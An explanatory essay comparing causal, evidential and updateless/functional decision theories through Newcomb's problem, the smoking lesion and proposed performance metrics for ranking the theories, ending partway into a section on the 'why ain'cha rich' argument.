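# Whether decision theories can be ranked as better or worse, and what "better" could mean

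## Decision problems and the three theories

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she cannot be certain what her choices will lead to. Most decision theorists accept the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility, which is an average of how good the act's possible outcomes are, with more weight on the likelier ones. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), rivals since the 1970s, and updateless decision theory (UDT), introduced in 2009, differ over how to set those weights. The three lead to the same choice in most everyday decisions. They lead to different choices when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, and when an agent would have benefited from committing to a choice beforehand.

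Defenders of each theory often say that theirs outperforms the others, but not all of them mean the same thing by this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) measures a theory by the average utility its followers would get if they faced a dilemma repeatedly. A defender of CDT can accept these results and still deny that another theory outperforms CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that, on this defender's view, CDT evaluates an act given the circumstances the agent is already in, however the agent came to be in them.

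Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors make claims of this kind without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Sjölander cites examples from both camps. James Joyce says that CDT "has it right" about a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, while Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares conclude that EDT does. The complaint is a little hard on Joyce, who made the remark in a book-length defence of CDT, but it is fair about the word "outperforms". Using that word requires a performance metric, a rule that scores decision theories on one scale, and the disputants have not agreed on one.

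### Acts, states and outcomes

A decision problem consists of the acts open to an agent, the possible states of the world, the outcome each act would have in each state, and the agent's own probabilities and utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. The numbers after the outcomes are utilities.

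| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take it.

The probabilities are usually degrees of belief, and the utilities measure how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. The order of preference alone does not determine the advice. Suppose the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but values them at 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. But multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the advice.

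That freedom makes it hard to rank theories by how well their followers do. Nothing in the formalism makes one person's 10 equal to another person's 10, so comparing people requires a further assumption. Most authors suppose that the agents are paid in money and that their utility rises in proportion to it. Authors also commonly stipulate that the agents have accurate beliefs about the problem they face. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an agent who thinks she is playing checkers when the game is chess will do badly, but her failure reveals little about her decision theory.

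### Evidence and influence

The umbrella case is easy because the walker's choice has no bearing on the weather. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a harder case, in which a student wonders whether to study for an exam. She considers two states, passing and failing. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she will have more fun by not studying, so she concludes that she need not study.

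She has misused the principle of act dominance. One act dominates another if it has a better result in every state that the act does not affect, but studying makes her more likely to pass, so passing and failing are not such states.

One repair is to let the weights vary with the act. Say the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without it; failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without it. Studying then comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study. This is the method of EDT, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965. Its formula for the value of an act a, summing over states s, is

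EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s, and P(s | a) is the probability of s conditional on a, which is the probability of a and s together divided by the probability of a. An agent who follows the formula in effect chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had chosen.

The trouble is that conditional probabilities register more than influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, although the one toss does nothing to the other. Defenders of CDT hold that only influence should count when an agent chooses. David Lewis's version, from 1981, secures this by changing what the sum runs over:

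EU(a) = Σ P(k) × U(a, k)

Each k is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. One hypothesis for the student is that she will pass only if she studies, and another is that she will pass regardless. Her act cannot affect which of them is true, so the weights P(k) are the same for every act. If her 90% and 20% reflect only the effect of studying, she gets 0.1 and −0.6 again, and the theories agree.

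CDT can be written in other ways. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested weighting each state by the probability that it would obtain if the agent were to perform the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version of the idea in 1978. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, in which do(a) means setting the act from outside and then recalculating only what the act causally affects.

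### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which EDT and CDT recommend different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the prediction was that she would one-box.

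| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that other authors tend to leave unsaid. Nobody can alter the boxes once the agent starts to deliberate, and she has ample time to decide. She cares only about the money she gets from this single round. Nothing she knows about herself, including how her deliberations are going, gives her reason to think the predictor more or less reliable in her own case. EDT needs that last condition because its formula uses her own probability, conditional on each act, that the predictor got her right. A record of 99% success with other people can supply that figure only if her own probability is also 99%.

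Granting all this, the EDT calculation is:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Her choice cannot change what is in the box, so she uses the same p for both acts:

- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

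Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the value of p. This calculation is the dominance argument in numerical form. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, and the act does not affect which it is, unlike in the student's case, where the act affects whether the student passes or fails.

With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the predictor need not be 99% accurate. A predictor could pass that threshold by using ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose, which is why Neal can deny that the problem is science fiction. Neal thinks it clear that a rational person facing such a predictor takes both boxes. But a nearly perfect predictor, Neal argues, would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, someone deliberating could then not tell whether she was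 the person or the simulation. Her choice might therefore cause the prediction, and CDT itself would recommend one box.

Two-boxers often imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, she would advise the agent to take both boxes. The agent knows this without hearing from her, so two-boxers argue that the agent should follow her advice. One-boxers are not persuaded, and point to how much money people who take only the opaque box win.

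The figures of $990,000 and $11,000 are EDT's own valuation of the two acts, so they don't prove that EDT performs better. CDT's valuation ranks the acts in the opposite order. Sjölander points out more generally that both formulas score acts, whereas comparing the theories requires a score for the theories themselves that applies to all of them alike.

### The smoking lesion

Critics of EDT usually cite a medical case in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. In the version from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. The agent gives herself an 80% chance of cancer conditional on smoking and a 20% chance conditional on abstaining.

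By the EDT formula, the value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and the value of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so she should abstain. By the CDT formula, smoking is better by 1, whatever her probability of cancer. The CDT answer looks right to most people, because by abstaining she would give up a pleasure without improving her health, and would only avoid bad news about a lesion she already has or lacks.

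Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle" defence. They argue that the lesion works by producing a desire the agent can feel. Once she has taken that desire into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an agent following a version of EDT built on this defence also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The two cases have much the same structure. In each, a background factor that the agent's act does not affect settles whether she gets the large prize, and she then decides whether to take a small sure gain. Gibbard and Harper argued that a consistent agent must therefore either two-box and smoke or one-box and abstain. Many people would prefer to one-box and smoke, and Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is meant to allow that combination.

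### From acts to policies

EDT and CDT both evaluate single acts, using the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed that the agent should instead think of itself as an algorithm that returns an output for each input. It should ask how the world would go if the algorithm returned one output or another everywhere that anything runs it or a logically equivalent algorithm. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent keeps considering possibilities even after evidence excludes them.

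McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for Dai's improved version, UDT1.1. In slightly simplified notation it is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, h) × U(h)

Here f is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each piece of evidence the agent might receive, and h is a complete history of everything the agent cares about. M(f, h) is the probability that h would occur if the agent's algorithm implemented f. The agent finds the best policy before using any evidence, then carries it out.

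Dai's original version chose an output for each input separately. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where the theory developed, gives an example in which this can fail. Somebody flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, chooses differently. If the agent works input by input, it can end up with $10 because it expects the simulation to choose $10. An agent that chooses a whole policy picks $20 for both sides of the coin.

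The difference from the older theories shows most clearly if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one just in case she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and sees the million takes both boxes, since there is nothing left to learn about their contents. Now compare the policies from the start. The policy of always taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The policy of taking only the large box when it is full, and the $1,000 when it is not, has 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. So a follower of UDT leaves $1,000 lying in plain view. (In counterfactual mugging, a case with a coin toss, the same reasoning has the agent hand over money for no return at all.)

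Functional decision theory (FDT), the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, is a close relative. A follower of FDT chooses as if setting the output of her decision function wherever that function is at work, in her own head or in a predictor's model of her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two sound calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum without either affecting the other. In Pearl's notation the value of an act is

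EU(a) = E[U | do(decision function returns a)]

where E stands for the expected value. In Newcomb's problem the prediction varies with the output of the function, so the agent compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. A lesion computes nothing about her decisions, so its presence stays the same whatever the function returns, and she smokes.

MacDermott and colleagues sort these theories along two dimensions, which give six combinations. A theory is evidential if the agent conditions on her choice, causal if she intervenes on it in a model of physical causes, and functional if she intervenes on it in a model that also contains logical connections, such as those between two copies of one program. A theory is updateful if she evaluates acts given what she has observed, and updateless if she evaluates whole decision rules without conditioning on observations. The last column of the table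 concerns a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | acts, by conditioning | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | acts, by physical intervention | both | both | defect |
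| Updateful FDT | acts, by logical intervention | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | rules, by conditioning | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | rules, by physical intervention | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | rules, by logical intervention | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT uses the same causal notion of dependence as CDT, but it recommends taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because the agent's decision rule was in place before the predictor examined her and a different rule would have led to a different prediction. Any advantage UDT has over CDT might therefore come from dropping the update, from using a different notion of dependence, or from both, and comparing the two theories' results is not enough to determine which.

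UDT is certainly updateless, but the rest of its classification is less clear. LessWrong describes it as evaluating consequences the way EDT does, while MacDermott and colleagues suspect that Dai had in mind the same kind of dependence that FDT uses, which would put UDT and FDT in the same cell. They add that neither theory has a formal definition precise enough to settle the matter.

A larger gap lies behind this one. To apply FDT, an agent must work out what would follow if a mathematical function had an output that it does not in fact have, and nobody has a general account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities. The answer seems obvious in the textbook cases, but in less tidy ones, anyone who reports how well FDT or UDT does has had to fill in part of the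 theory themselves.

### Many causal theories under one name

CDT is hard to define for a different reason. Lewis thought in 1981 that the causal theories of the time differed in little more than notation. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that whether or not this was true then, the label now covers a family of rival views. They all recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem because that act dominates, but they disagree about cases where neither act dominates.

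Suppose a demon has predicted, almost infallibly, whether an agent will choose Up or Down, and her payoffs are as follows.

| | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

Up is better if the demon predicted Up, and Down is better if the demon predicted Down. EDT recommends Down, because the demon is almost certainly right and so only the 34 and the 44 matter. Lewis's formula gives no fixed answer, because the result depends on how probable the agent thinks each prediction is. Up has the higher causal expected utility if she thinks the probability that the demon predicted Up is above 25%, and Down does if she thinks it is below 25%. But her best evidence about the prediction is her own inclination, so leaning towards either act tends to make that act look better.

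An option can also look worse the more an agent leans toward it. In a well-known story, a man meets Death in Damascus and can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city the man will be in and will be waiting there, so the more the man leans toward one city, the better the other looks.

For cases like the table, Weatherson finds four groups of causal decision theorists:

- Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson side with EDT here and compare the payoffs for correct predictions. They recommend Down, since 44 is more than 34.
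- Ralph Wedgwood, Dmitri Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett compare the sums of the rows. They recommend Up, since 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44.
- Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco hold that either choice is rationally permissible.
- James Joyce makes the answer depend on how likely the agent thinks each choice is when she begins to deliberate.

All of these causal theories recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. EDT, by contrast, is a single theory on Weatherson's account, the one Arif Ahmed defends. So "EDT outperforms CDT" has a fairly clear meaning when one act dominates. When neither does, the meaning is unclear until someone specifies the causal theory, so Weatherson picks Gallow's before comparing results.

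## Three ways to compare the outcomes of two theories

A natural proposal is that the better decision theory is the one whose recommendations lead to better outcomes for the agent. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that this proposal is incomplete because it does not specify what should differ between the two cases being compared and what should stay the same.

The difference between these comparisons rarely matters in everyday life. Suppose a walker left her umbrella at home and got wet. Someone could compare her with walkers who brought umbrellas, imagine her bringing one that morning, or imagine her as a more cautious person who always carries one. In all three comparisons, the walker with the umbrella stays dry. In Newcomb's problem, however, which theory does better depends on which comparison is used.

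### Falling past the fifth floor

The blogger illustrates the difficulty with a person who has fallen from the top of the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory" recommends that she float gently to the ground, which she cannot do, but it agrees with CDT about everything else. Floating would have a much better outcome than hitting the pavement, so if we score theories by the outcomes of whatever they recommend, we reach the absurd conclusion that Floating Decision Theory beats CDT.

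The blogger thinks Newcomb's problem has a less obvious form of the same defect. If the predictor succeeds because the agent's physical makeup already determines what she will do, then she cannot do anything else, yet the problem requires us to treat her choice as free.

One commenter objects that a decision theory only has to handle the choices an agent faces. If an agent really could float, for instance because she suddenly remembered that she was wearing flying boots, she should do so. A theory is not defective just because that option never comes up.

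This seems right about floating. A decision problem includes a set of available acts, and the falling person's set does not include floating, so a theory that recommends it has not solved her problem. But Newcomb's problem stipulates that both acts are available. A predictor who is right 99% of the time need not make either act impossible, since one person in a hundred does what he did not predict. The blogger also concedes that physical law constrains ordinary choices in much the same way.

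But the objection leaves open whether the predictor would have foreseen the choice if someone who took one box had taken both. The comparison between EDT and CDT depends on the answer, which a list of available acts does not provide.

### Eight readings of "better"

The blogger lists eight things that "theory X is better than theory Y" might mean. They fall into three groups. The first takes agents as they are, the second changes only the act, and the third changes the agent's theory or the makeup that leads her to it.

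| Test | X is better than Y if ... |
|---|---|
| Agents as they are | agents who more often choose what X favours do better than agents who more often choose what Y favours |
| Agents as they are | agents who adopt or apply X do better than agents who adopt or apply Y |
| Alter the act | a miracle that overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice would turn out better if it produced X's choice than if it produced Y's |
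| Alter the theory | a miracle at the moment when the agent got her makeup would turn out better if it led her to choose as X recommends |
| Alter the theory | the same miracle would turn out better if it led her to apply X |
| Alter the theory | agents whose programming inclines them to adopt X, when they consider the matter, do better than agents inclined to adopt Y |
| Alter the theory | programmers whose agents reason in a way that favours one choice produce more successful agents than programmers whose agents favour the other |
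| Alter the theory | programmers inclined to accept or apply X produce more successful agents than programmers inclined towards Y |

The last three rows fit the grouping loosely. As they are worded, a researcher could check them by observing existing agents and programmers. They belong with the theory test if the aim is to learn what changing an agent's inclinations or a programmer's code would do, which is presumably what someone designing an agent wants to know.

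Several rows differ only in whether the agent applies a theory or merely acts as the theory recommends. The LessWrong post *How can we compare decision theories?* describes a case where this difference changes the result. Omega, an imaginary being that is extraordinarily good at prediction, offers two envelopes. The right one holds $1,000. The left one holds $1 billion if and only if the chooser does not use theory A to decide. Anyone who uses A therefore finds the left envelope empty and can get at most $1,000. But if someone who has never heard of A asks a follower of A for advice, the follower will tell her to take the left envelope, and she will get the billion. Theory A therefore does badly if we compare the people who apply it, but very well if we compare those who merely take its advice.

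In a variant, Omega has simulated the chooser in another problem, where theories A and B recommend different acts. The left envelope holds $1,000,000 if the simulation chose the act B recommends. Here, someone who would choose that act out of habit does as well as a convinced follower of B, because the prize depends only on what she would choose.

### Watching people choose

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares the decision theorist to a pharmacologist testing a drug. The pharmacologist varies the treatment and measures the effect on the disease, while the decision theorist can vary either the act or the theory and measure how well the agent does. The decision theorist doesn't need to run a real experiment, because the results follow from the description of the case.

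In the simplest study, an observer records people's choices and winnings without varying anything. Suppose 200 people face Newcomb's problem. A hundred take one box and a hundred take both, and the predictor is right about 99 people in each group. The one-boxers then average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000.

These are the values EDT gives the two acts because, as MacDermott and colleagues explain, a person can gather the information EDT needs just by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they saw, what they did and how they fared. The blogger says EDT wins this comparison more or less by definition.

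That is true if the observer sorts people by what they choose, but it can be false if she sorts them by the theory they follow, as the smoking lesion shows. Suppose that half the population smokes and half gets cancer, with the same rates as before: 80% among smokers and 20% among abstainers. Smokers then average −7 and abstainers −2. Suppose also that one small group follows CDT and another follows EDT, and that the lesion has no influence on which theory people follow. Half of each group will get cancer. The followers of CDT smoke, and average 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4. The followers of EDT, if they go by the figures for the whole population, abstain and average 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5. So followers of EDT do worse on average than followers of CDT, even though people who abstain, as EDT recommends, do better on average than people who smoke.

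A follower of EDT could avoid this result with a version of the tickle defence. She knows that she follows EDT, and the lesion does not influence what followers of EDT do, so smoking would give her no evidence that she has it. She would then smoke too, and the two groups would do equally well.

### Changing the act and nothing else

Greene illustrates the case for CDT with a version of Newcomb's problem from the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he predicted whether you would accept, and he put $1,000,000 into your account if he thought you would refuse. Your choice on Monday can't change what he deposited, so accepting leaves you $1,000 richer than refusing would, whether or not the million is there.

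To test this by experiment, a researcher would have to assign the acts. MacDermott and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which agents facing the problem receive random instructions to take one box or both. The instructions must come from outside so that the predictor cannot foresee them. If 40% of the opaque boxes are full, the one-boxing group will average $400,000 and the two-boxing group $401,000. The two-boxing group will average $1,000 more whatever the percentage is.

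In this trial the predictor is right only half the time, because the acts now depend on something like a coin toss that he could not foresee. A one-boxer may object that the researcher has removed the feature that made the problem interesting. A two-boxer will answer that the predictor's 99% record is for people who choose for themselves, and that breaking the link between act and prediction is the only way to isolate what the act does. The two-boxer is right that the trial measures the effect of the act. But the one-boxer denies that an agent should choose on the basis of that effect, and the trial does not show that an agent should.

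Greene describes another experiment, which varies the theory and lets the predictor respond. People whose theory recommends one-boxing then tend to get $1,000,000, while those whose theory recommends two-boxing tend to get $1,000. Greene therefore thinks that a person who cares only about causal effects can favour one-boxing, if she studies the effects of theories instead of acts. Greene treats the predictor's response to the theory as part of the problem's description. Sjölander makes that response an explicit variable, and the ranking depends on it.

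### A score for theories

Sjölander's model consists of structural equations, each of which gives a variable as a function of whatever directly influences it. For the smoking lesion they are:

- G := f_G(ε_G), whether the person has the lesion
- D := f_D(ε_D), the decision theory she follows
- M := f_M(D, ε_M), her own model of the world
- A := f_A(D, M, G, ε_A), whether she smokes
- Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y), whether she gets cancer
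- U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U), her utility

The sign := shows that influence runs from right to left. Each ε stands for everything else that influences the variable, and the functions can take any form. Sjölander allows smoking to cause cancer in some people, which the usual story does not. A full set of ε values determines everything about a person, so Sjölander treats an agent as one such set and a population as a probability distribution over such sets. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and recalculates the variables that depend on it.

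The variable D determines how a person gets from her model M to an act. A follower of EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility of the people who do a. A follower of CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility that would result if something made everybody do a. Sjölander adds a new theory, personal decision theory (PDT), whose follower maximises the utility that she herself would get from the act.

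The performance metric is E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if everybody followed theory d. Sjölander has in mind a policymaker who can influence how people decide, through education or regulation, and wants to know which theory to promote.

The metric does not rank the theories without further assumptions. People may have false beliefs, and a theory may also affect them in ways that have nothing to do with the acts it recommends. Following CDT could make people so introspective that they become unhappy, for example. So Sjölander makes two assumptions:

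- Correct models: a follower of each theory has the right value for whatever her theory tells her to maximise.
- No direct effect: U(a, d) = U(a), so a theory affects people's utility only through the act it leads them to choose.

Greene requires something much like the correct-models assumption. Decision theorists usually define a problem by what the agent believes, but an experiment takes place in the actual world. Greene's remedy is to construct a situation in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and then work out how agents would do there on average.

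The no-direct-effect assumption is stronger than it looks, because people can care about how they decide. A commenter on the blog post imagines buying a sedan for $10,000, trading it and $5 for a motorcycle, trading that and another $5 for a sports car, and selling the sports car for $9,995. The commenter would be out $15 and have no vehicle, but would have enjoyed all three. Someone could similarly enjoy taking risks, or prefer a simple rule to a complicated one.

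### Why CDT and PDT win

If their models are correct, all followers of EDT choose the same act, because they all maximise the same population average. The same goes for followers of CDT. Sjölander uses this and the no-direct-effect assumption to prove that CDT does at least as well as EDT.

If a theory affects utility only through acts, having everybody follow it gives the same average utility as having everybody do the act it recommends. CDT recommends the act with the highest average, so no theory that recommends one act to everybody, as EDT does, can score higher than CDT.

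But the result adds little to the dispute. Under these assumptions, a theory's score is the value that CDT's formula gives to the act the theory recommends, so a defender of EDT who rejects that formula has no reason to be persuaded when CDT scores highest.

The followers of EDT are also at a disadvantage. Their "correct" figures describe the population before the policymaker intervened, when the lesion still made some people more likely to smoke. Once everybody follows EDT, the lesion no longer influences who smokes, but they still use the old figures and so give up smoking for no benefit.

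Sjölander's other main theorem is that no theory scores higher than PDT. Suppose that 60% of people get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, and the other 40% get the reverse. If everybody follows CDT, everybody smokes and the average utility is 0.6. If everybody follows PDT, each person does what suits her and the average is 1.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the correct-models assumption gives a follower of PDT perfect knowledge of what each act would bring her but gives a follower of CDT only population averages. Lewis's version of CDT uses the agent's own probabilities about how things depend on her act, so a follower who knew as much about herself as the follower of PDT does would make the same choice. Sjölander suspects that some authors have meant something like PDT by "CDT" all along. The theorem seems to measure the value of knowing about oneself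 rather than the superiority of one rule over another.

### When the theory affects the prediction

For Newcomb's problem, Sjölander changes the meaning of some variables. A is now 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and Y is 1 if the predictor expects her to take both. G stands for everything apart from her theory that the predictor uses, such as her age, sex and education. With x for the small prize and z for the large one, the equations are:

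- G := f_G(ε_G)
- D := f_D(G, ε_D)
- M := f_M(G, D, ε_M)
- Y := f_Y(G, D, ε_Y)
- A := f_A(D, M, G, ε_A)
- U := xA + z(1 − Y)

The act A and the prediction Y do not appear in each other's equations, because the prediction comes first and the agent does not know what the predictor expects. But the theory D does appear in the equation for Y, because a good predictor might notice things that an agent's theory influences, such as her eye movements, body language or brain activity. In that case the theory affects her winnings through the prediction as well as through her act, so the no-direct-effect assumption fails and the theorems no longer apply.

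The scores are still easy to calculate. The average winnings if everybody follows theory d are

E(U(d)) = x × P(A(d) = 1) + z × (1 − P(Y(d) = 1))

where A(d) and Y(d) are the act and the prediction that would result. Followers of CDT always take both boxes. Followers of EDT always take one, provided that the predictor is accurate enough. So

E(U(CDT)) = x + z × (1 − P(Y(CDT) = 1))

E(U(EDT)) = z × (1 − P(Y(EDT) = 1))

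Let Δ stand for P(Y(CDT) = 1) − P(Y(EDT) = 1), which is how much likelier the predictor is to expect two-boxing if people follow CDT than if they follow EDT. Subtracting one score from the other gives

E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = x − zΔ

CDT therefore comes out ahead only if Δ is less than x/z. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is 0.001.

| Δ | Theory with the higher average | Lead |
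|---|---|---|
| 0 | CDT | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | neither | $0 |
| 0.5 | EDT | $499,000 |
| 0.98 | EDT | $979,000 |
| 1 | EDT | $999,000 |

At Δ = 0.98, the predictor can be right about 99% of each theory's followers even after the policymaker has changed what people believe. This gives the same averages as the observer found by watching people choose. But EDT also wins with a much less sensitive predictor, as long as converting people from CDT to EDT changes the prediction for more than one person in a thousand.

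Sjölander also assumes that the predictor treats two theories alike if they recommend the same act to everybody. In this problem, PDT recommends taking both boxes, so it ties with CDT on the metric. FDT and UDT recommend taking one, so they tie with EDT.

A theory that randomises may do better than all of these. Suppose it tells people to take both boxes with probability p, and the predictor then predicts two-boxing with probability q(p). The average payoff is xp + z(1 − q(p)), so a small increase in p raises the average if q rises by less than x/z times as much. For example, suppose the predictor always predicts the more likely act, and predicts one-boxing when the two are equally likely. If everybody tosses a fair coin to decide, everybody finds the opaque box full, and half of them also take the $1,000. They average $1,000,500, $500 more than followers of EDT would get.

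### Is the metric neutral?

The ratio x/z also appears in the condition for EDT to recommend one-boxing, but there it applies to a different quantity. EDT recommends one-boxing if

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) > x/z

The left-hand side measures how closely predictions match acts in the population as it is, while Δ measures how much the predictions would change if somebody changed people's theories. The match can be almost perfect even when Δ is zero.

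Imagine a country where everybody who studied in the north follows EDT and everybody who studied in the south follows CDT. The predictor knows this and bases its predictions only on where people studied. Those who studied in the north take one box and get $1,000,000, while those who studied in the south take both and get $1,000. Comparing the followers of the two theories therefore puts EDT ahead by $999,000 per person.

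Now suppose a policymaker converts everybody to EDT. Nobody's place of study changes, so the predictions don't change. The southerners leave $1,000 behind and find the opaque box empty. If the policymaker converts everybody to CDT instead, the southerners keep their $1,000 and the northerners get $1,001,000. CDT scores $1,000 higher on Sjölander's metric.

This repeats Newcomb's problem with theories in place of acts. An evidentialist may ask why the metric should be E(U(d)), which intervenes on the theory, rather than E(U | D = d), which conditions on it. Updateless CDT and updateless EDT differ in the same way, and Sjölander's metric has the form of updateless CDT.

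The best defence of the metric is that it answers the policymaker's question. She is not part of the population, so if her decision to promote a theory is no evidence of where people studied, conditioning on that decision gives the same figures as intervening on it. She can then use E(U(d)) whether she follows EDT or CDT, and in that role the metric seems neutral between them.

This comparison is not neutral for someone evaluating the theory she herself follows. A northerner who follows EDT can see that people like her are rich, and by EDT's standard, that counts in favour of EDT. A southerner who follows CDT can reply that the northerners would have been richer still if they had taken both boxes. Knowing what a policymaker should do does not resolve their disagreement.

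The policymaker also changes everybody's theory at once. This makes no difference in Sjölander's model, which assumes that people act independently of each other, but it makes a large difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each twin gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Each twin then gets 3 if both follow EDT, and 1 if both follow CDT. But if a researcher changes only one twin's theory, and the other twin acts as she would have anyway, the first twin gets 1 more by defecting with CDT than by cooperating with EDT: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Anyone who runs the theory test therefore has to specify whose theory she is changing.

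MacDermott and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in what it means to change the policy of a program that has a copy. Changing the physical result of compiling one program leaves the copy alone, while changing how the source code compiles in every case affects both. FDT evaluates the second kind of change. It is at least clear what data an experimenter would have to collect for EDT and CDT, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to discover the effects of the change FDT evaluates through observation or experiment.

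In the post *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argues that there is no agreed way to tell which theory does better, even in a single problem. Oesterheld thinks it plausible that finding a metric is "decision theory-complete", meaning that settling on a metric is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory. One can also fairly easily match plausible metrics with plausible theories.

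The experiments in this debate support the point about matching. Observing what people choose yields EDT's values, and assigning acts at random yields CDT's. MacDermott and colleagues note that assigning decision rules at random yields the values of updateless CDT. The point about difficulty is more of a conjecture, and it doesn't apply to everyone. A legislator deciding what schools should teach can choose a metric to suit that purpose without first deciding whether to take one box or two. But a person facing the boxes has no such purpose to guide her. To choose a metric, she has to decide whether the prediction should vary with her act, which is what EDT and CDT disagree about.

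## The argument that the better theory makes its followers richer

One-boxers in Newcomb's problem usually end up far richer than two-boxers, and many defenders of EDT think this shows that taking both boxes is a mistake. Their argument takes its name from one-boxers' taunt to two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

### From average returns to a rational choice

The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price set out the argument in steps in 2012. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reuse those steps for a case of their own. Applied to Newcomb's problem, they are:

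1. On average, people who take one box get more than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better than taking both.
4. So CDT commits anyone facing the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price suppose a predictor who is right 95% of the time. With the usual prizes, one-boxers then average $950,000 and two-boxers $51,000, and two-boxers don't dispute these averages. Neal points out that the argument should work just as well if the predictor is right 51% of the time.

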